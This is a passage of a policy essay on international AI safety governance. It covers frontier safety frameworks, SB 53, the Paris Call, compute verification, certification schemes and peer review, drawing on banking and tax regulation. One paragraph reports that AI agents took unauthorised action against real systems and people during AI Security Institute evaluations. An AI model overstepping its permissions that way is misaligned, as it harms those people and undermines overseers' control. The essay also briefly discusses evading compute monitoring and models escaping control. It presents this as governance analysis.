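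Anthropic supported SB 53, which fits Walter's argument about compliance costs. It already had the most detailed framework, so complying would cost it relatively little, and the law would make competitors that had done less do the same work. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill.

International work also had some influence. The Assembly committee's analysis relies on the International AI Safety Report, written by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, to explain the risks of frontier models. The summit helped to spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so that legislators could plausibly call it an industry practice. If only those three had published frameworks, opponents could have argued more easily that California was imposing a few companies' preferences on everyone else.

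Once the rules existed, they probably did more than the Seoul promise to keep companies working on their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Yet many of those revisions weakened older commitments, so the deadlines seem to have made the frameworks more complete but not stricter.

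The clearest sign that the summit itself mattered comes from companies based outside the United States and the European Union. Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada all published frameworks before California passed SB 53, so that law cannot have required them to. The Seoul promise is the most natural explanation for why they published. However, it did not ensure that their policies were demanding, as Cohere's framework received the lowest score of the 12.

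## Whether the conditions for real convergence hold in frontier AI

The Seoul promise led several companies to publish safety frameworks but did not make the frameworks strict. Experience with regulating banking, money laundering, tax and food helps explain why. In those fields, guidance changed conduct mostly where certain conditions held, and six of these conditions seem to matter most.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
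|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check conduct | Ballast tanks on oil ships | Mostly absent, since companies report on themselves |
| The cost is bearable | Singapore's healthy banks and strict capital rules | Present for publishing reports, doubtful for delaying a model |
| Markets or other laws supply a penalty or benefit | FATF's lists, EU tax directives | Present in a few places, such as the EU and California |
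| National agencies can enforce the rules | Tax havens that checked their banks' reports | Present in very few countries |
| The dominant markets agree | The 1988 capital accord | Absent |
| Somebody reviews progress | The OECD's tax reviews | Absent from the Paris Call |

Guidance has sometimes worked without one of these conditions. For example, automatic exchange of tax data spread without the United States. A missing condition therefore makes real convergence less likely but does not rule it out.

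### What outsiders can see of a frontier developer

Frontier AI has one clear advantage over the older fields: it has few developers. Researchers testing the rules on shell companies had to write to about 3,700 firms, whereas an inspector could cover most frontier development by visiting perhaps a dozen developers.

The number of companies with dangerous models may not stay small. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, somebody could match a $100 million model four years later for

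$100 million ÷ 10² = $1 million.

Even when there are only a few developers, one of them can train a model and use it for its own research for months before anyone outside knows it exists. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call covers internal use, so the signatories evidently see some risk there. But outside evaluators cannot test a model that its developer has not disclosed.

Several laws cover models based on how much computing was used to train them. This measure looks like AI's equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, but it is much harder to check. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect unreported training runs.

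Better checks are possible, but the most useful ones do not exist yet. Cloud providers already keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. Nobody has systematically tested it against a company that is trying to hide, and even honest errors would cause trouble. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs in a data centre are AI training and the software misjudges 5 per cent of each kind. It would correctly flag nine or ten jobs, and wrongly flag

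990 × 0.05 ≈ 50.

Chips that securely count their own operations would be better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. So a treaty that depended on such chips could not work properly for at least five years.

Even a perfect count of operations would only indirectly measure what a model can do. To measure that directly, evaluators have to test the model itself, and they are still learning how. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Because a model can act while it is being tested, evaluators face a problem that bank supervisors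 did not have when they argued about how to value bad loans.

### Costs, penalties and the agencies that would impose them

A large AI company can easily afford to write a safety framework, but if it delays a model, it may lose customers to rivals. The Basel accord eased the same worry for American banks by holding their foreign rivals to the same capital ratio. AI developers have no such agreement, which helps to explain why several of them weakened their promises to pause.

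Most penalties have little to do with international guidance. The EU can enforce the AI Act, California can fine companies that break their own frameworks, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could have a new model suspended within days. None of these governments acts because another country has failed an international review.

Penalties for hiding an accident are especially rare. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents in their 20 jurisdictions, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Only EU law sets fines. Penalties matter because a developer usually learns of a problem first and decides whether to tell anyone. Schwab and colleagues cite other researchers who call this difficulty "detection asymmetry".

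Few countries have an agency that could impose a penalty on a developer. The same study counted 31 public bodies created specifically for AI, of which only four have enforcement powers. One is the EU's AI Office, two are in the United Arab Emirates, and the fourth exists only in a Kenyan bill. Older regulators often have such powers, but a financial supervisor, for example, can order a bank to stop using a model but cannot order the developer to retrain it.

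### Rival powers and slow reviews

The United States and China host most frontier developers, and neither signed the Paris Call. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains why agreement may be harder than for nuclear power or aviation. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas each leading AI country wants to stay ahead of the others. Some might also use safety inspections to learn a rival's secrets.

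The American and Chinese governments both want to avoid a global catastrophe and to keep small groups from getting dangerous capabilities through downloadable models, so they might agree on something narrow. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that a joint American and Chinese track would suit standards that build trust, such as incident response plans, and would leave safety thresholds to countries that are already closely aligned. An incident plan is probably easier to share because it need not disclose how a company built its model.

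Reviews are also slow compared with AI development. The International Organization for Standardization typically revises a standard every five years, though a committee can start earlier. The computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. If that continued for five years, the largest models would use

2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000

times as much computing as when the committee wrote the standard. Tax reviewers were slower still. The OECD published its standard for automatic exchange in 2014, and most reviews of how countries applied it took place in 2022. That delay did little harm because bank accounts in 2022 worked much as they had in 2014.

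### Two promises of the Paris Call, compared

Walter's grid predicts mock compliance where a standard is both expensive to follow and hard to check. Two promises in the Paris Call fall in different places on this grid.

The first promise is to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and to create a shared repository. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, the repository could include risk assessments and stress-test results. The second promise applies only to developers, who are "committed to working on" their internal governance, which should make clear who is responsible for what, have enough resources and include "independent oversight".

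| | Publishing findings in a standard format | Independent oversight inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Low for reassuring results, high for alarming ones | Low to appoint a board, high to let it delay a model |
| Monitoring cost | Low, except for results the company leaves out | High, because the important decisions are private |
| Place on Walter's grid | Mostly cheap and easy to check | Expensive and hard to check |
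| Prediction | Most signatories publish, but leave out the worst results | Most signatories adopt it only in name |

Publishing adds little burden because leading developers already release long reports on how they tested their models. Putting the same results into a common template takes some work but reveals little new information. Anyone can check whether the repository exists and which companies have used it.

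The weakness is the word "non-sensitive". Imagine that a company runs 40 tests on a new model. In 36 the results are reassuring, and in four the model gives real help with a cyberattack. The company withholds the four as sensitive, perhaps for the good reason that details would help attackers. Readers then see no dangerous results in 36 tests, when the true rate is

4 ÷ 40 = 10 per cent.

A company could fix most of this without publishing anything dangerous by listing its planned tests in advance, then stating how many results it withheld and on which subjects. A government institute could see the full set and confirm that the public summary was fair. If signatories fill the repository but refuse to say what is missing, they will have kept the most important part of their promise in name only.

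Oversight is more likely to be widely adopted in name only. A company can quickly appoint a committee and describe it on its website. The committee constrains the company only when it tells the chief executive that a model isn't ready, and outsiders would rarely hear about it. The commitment is also worded so loosely that a company still "working on" its governance structure in 2030 would arguably have kept its promise.

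*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, suggests what to look for. It welcomed calls by frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. It says the evaluators' organisation should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. The evaluators should also control what they publish and disclose how much access they had. These conditions are for outsiders, so an internal board could not meet all of them. But a board is not independent in any useful sense if the chief executive can dismiss its members and they cannot see models before the company uses them internally.

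Adoption would appear nominal if companies created new oversight boards but there was no sign that any board had changed a decision. A company could disprove this charge by publishing each year how often its overseers objected and what happened next. A report of no objections would be ambiguous, because the models might have been safe. If a company publicly delayed even one release on its overseers' advice and lost substantial sales as a result, that would be strong evidence that the prediction of nominal adoption was wrong.

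Researchers should record now what each company published, and who oversaw its safety decisions, before November 2026. A year later they could compare the signatories with Google and Meta, which did not sign. They should leave out Sakana AI, which Stanciuc lists as a signatory but the Dutch government does not. The comparison would need care because European and American law requires some of these companies to publish safety information anyway. Contributions to the shared repository are the best thing to watch, since no law requires them.

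### Whether states without frontier developers can constrain them

Most of the governments that signed the Paris Call have no frontier developer at home. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that such countries cannot control how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that trying to do so wastes influence they could use elsewhere.

Leicht's main evidence is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has repeatedly delayed. Leicht expects bigger setbacks if a rule becomes burdensome, because a developer can then ask the American government to intervene. The EU's 2016 privacy law spread abroad partly because few politicians were paying attention while officials and companies got used to it. AI rules have no such quiet period, because the American government now watches closely for foreign rules that bind American technology companies, and European governments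 fear retaliation.

Koonin reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Koonin argues that because the research is public and computing is for sale, no single country can limit what AI systems become capable of, though countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders. This argument is stronger for capabilities several years from now than for the newest models, which a handful of companies build.

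Others think Europe can influence these models because developers sell the same ones everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda (2025), who points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. A company that has trained a model to refuse help with biological weapons would have to pay to create a less restrictive version for other markets, so it is likely to sell the safer one everywhere.

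Christoph (2026) replies that a company can comply with much of the law separately in each market. It can sell the same model everywhere and write the full risk assessment only for Europe. The exception is a rule that forces a change to the model, and Christoph thinks the EU could shape those changes only if it specified them early enough.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of rule. A safeguard spreads if making a separate version costs the company more than keeping the safeguard in its other markets. For example, if a second version would cost 30 and the safeguard would lose the company 10 in sales outside Europe, the company keeps the safeguard everywhere. But if the rule requires only a report that costs 2 for each market, the company writes one only for Europe. And when the safeguard is a filter around the model, developers can switch it on only for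 customers in one country, so a second version costs almost nothing.

Researchers could test this cheaply with the method used in the shell-company emails, by buying access to the same model in several countries, sending it the same dangerous requests, and comparing how often it refuses. Fewer refusals outside Europe would be good evidence for Christoph's view. Equal refusal rates would not prove that European law was responsible, since the developer might have added the safeguard anyway.

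Leicht anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that, legally, domestic rules only set conditions for market entry, but he thinks the distinction hardly matters if meeting them means changing how a company develops its models. That comes close to conceding that an important market can influence development, but he doubts that Europe could withstand American pressure once the influence became burdensome. He also calls the safety chapter of the EU's code "very effective" as a way to implement the Act, but doubts that it adds much to California's law.

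Leicht is probably right about rules that are expensive to follow. The EU softened its bank trading rules when the United States delayed its own, and the Inclusive Framework exempted American companies from much of the minimum tax. He is less convincing about rules that are cheap to follow, particularly those that resemble what American states already require, because a developer has little reason to ask Washington for help against them. Whichever side is right, rules on market entry do not cover a model that its developer uses internally and never sells.

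Countries without frontier developers have other uses for their influence. Leicht would have them prepare for criminals who misuse AI and for the loss of jobs and income to foreign companies. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that they keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that superintelligent AI refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. That request would be far more demanding than anything in the Paris Call, and the countries would have to make it while depending on the same two powers for access to AI.

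### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues make the most developed proposal for adding a penalty, modeled on aviation regulation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot punish anyone, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China and the EU have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly abroad therefore has a strong reason to keep its inspectors competent.

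For AI, the scheme would work in four steps.

1. A new International AI Organization agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
2. It examines whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them, and it certifies the countries that pass.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified country played a part in making them.
4. Certified countries also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.

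The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, so national regulators would still inspect developers. Trager and colleagues think this would ease fears that foreign inspectors might steal secrets. They also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, a country has to find the political will to punish a cheat, and each hopes another will do it. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and a country would have to act to avoid imposing it.

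The proposal meets several conditions that the Paris Call does not, and the tanker rules show that the threat of exclusion from foreign ports can bring about expensive changes in conduct. But the import ban would be hard to enforce, because almost any product might have involved AI somewhere in its design or manufacture, whereas an airport can easily tell which country's airline has landed. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

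The scheme also depends on the largest markets joining. If the United States stayed out, the certified countries would have to refuse many American products or make an exception. The history of the minimum tax suggests they would make the exception. Trager and colleagues warn that if even a few key markets left, others could follow. They suggest a small group of countries might start, which would make agreement easier but weaken the threat.

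Exact figures also go out of date quickly. Their 2023 paper proposed, as an example, licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. California and South Korea have since chosen thresholds 100 times higher.

### Peer review without a blacklist

Peer review would be easier to start, because governments could agree to it without restricting trade. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar recommends FATF as a model for the Hiroshima Process. FATF also began with the G7 and later brought in China and Saudi Arabia. It encouraged countries to create specialised units to investigate suspicious payments, and Shankar thinks AI safety institutes could play a similar role. Regional bodies could adapt the guidance to local risks, as they do for money laundering.

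Shankar acknowledges that FATF's penalty, which relies on banks being wary of listed countries, does not transfer easily to AI. An AI equivalent might limit a listed country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but the G7 countries would first have to align their own AI policies much more closely.

Such a list would also threaten the wrong countries. Losing access to American models would seriously harm Kenya or Chile, where nobody is training a frontier model, but would not threaten the United States. FATF's lists have a similar bias, but it would be worse with AI because the countries with the developers are the safest from the penalty.

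Review could still do some good without a list. The OECD's tax reviewers got governments to fix most of the legal gaps they found, although outside pressure probably helped. Reviewers of the Paris Call could check whether each government has a channel for whistleblowers and somebody to receive incident reports. They should test these directly, perhaps by submitting a trial report and timing the response. FATF's older grades were a poor guide to how firms behaved, and interviews with AI officials would probably be no better.

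### Government contracts and help for weak agencies

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys without other countries' agreement. Japan already does this by requiring check sheets from suppliers. Brookings, an American research institute, proposes that middle powers make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy from one another. The proposal is meant to give their own technology companies a larger market, but the same contracts could require suppliers to pass an independent safety test, and suppliers would find that requirement harder to ignore from a group of governments than from any one of them.

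A government buying AI systems can demand evidence before it pays, and a company that refuses may lose the contract. This does not affect companies that can do without the contract, or models that never go on sale. Governments also want the best systems for their hospitals and armed forces, so if only one developer had the most capable model and it refused the test, many governments would probably buy the model anyway. A further problem with joint purchasing from domestic suppliers is that it puts pressure on the companies least likely to be building frontier models.

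Helping countries build capacity has fewer opponents. Under the certification scheme, the international organisation would monitor companies directly for any government that asked it to, so small countries could share one set of experts. The Paris Call gives a smaller role to the international network of AI institutes, which could make test methods and results accessible to more countries.

Shared inspectors would help countries that want to enforce a rule but cannot. They would not help a government that has experts but gives them no authority. Schwab and colleagues found that Canada had a body to evaluate models but did not require anyone to report serious incidents. Shared inspectors would also be of little use to a country with no developers unless they could examine models built abroad, which requires the consent of the developer or its home government. Their findings might also go unused,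 as happened when South Africa's tax authority received detailed data on foreign accounts and used little of it.

### Where the comparisons break down

Older standards were based on a long record of failures. Bank supervisors could study thousands of bad loans, and food scientists could count how many bacteria survive at 66°C. Nobody has comparable data on a model that escapes human control, so a committee that set an exact limit today would largely be guessing. The lack of data also makes it harder to tell whether a rule works, because years without a disaster might mean the rule was effective or the danger was small.

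Crises such as those of 2001 and 2008 also drove much of the change in the older fields. Schwab and colleagues summarise work for the research institute Chatham House by Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), who think meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis. If they are right, today's weak response gives little evidence of what governments would do later. But banking standards could be repaired after banks failed, and the worst outcomes people fear from AI might leave less opportunity to try again.

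The best argument for keeping guidance vague for now is that AI is changing quickly. Experimentalists such as Sabel and Zeitlin would expect an early, exact rule to focus attention on the wrong thing. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a mild example. Ansari notes that some researchers already recommend raising it to 10²⁶, and a company can improve a model in ways that the original count of operations doesn't capture. Much national guidance was written when models were considerably less capable than they are now.

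The objection is that vagueness also protects companies that do nothing. Schwab and colleagues point out that a company never clearly breaks a duty to report an incident "promptly" at any particular moment. The experimentalist defence also needs results that participants can compare, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

Governments can be more precise about some rules than others. They know enough to decide who should receive an incident report, what it should contain and whether it is due in 24 hours or 15 days, but too little to set a maximum acceptable score for AI models on a biological weapons test. The reporting rules would remain useful even if the tests changed completely.

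Even an exact reporting duty need not carry a heavy fine. India's planned national database of AI incidents deliberately separates reporting from punishment, and an Indian advisory committee recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to financial firms that disclose problems early. This applies the learning explanation and suits mistakes that companies are willing to admit, but it works poorly when a developer expects disclosure to delay its next model. A regulator could be lenient with companies that report an incident in time and fine those that hide one.
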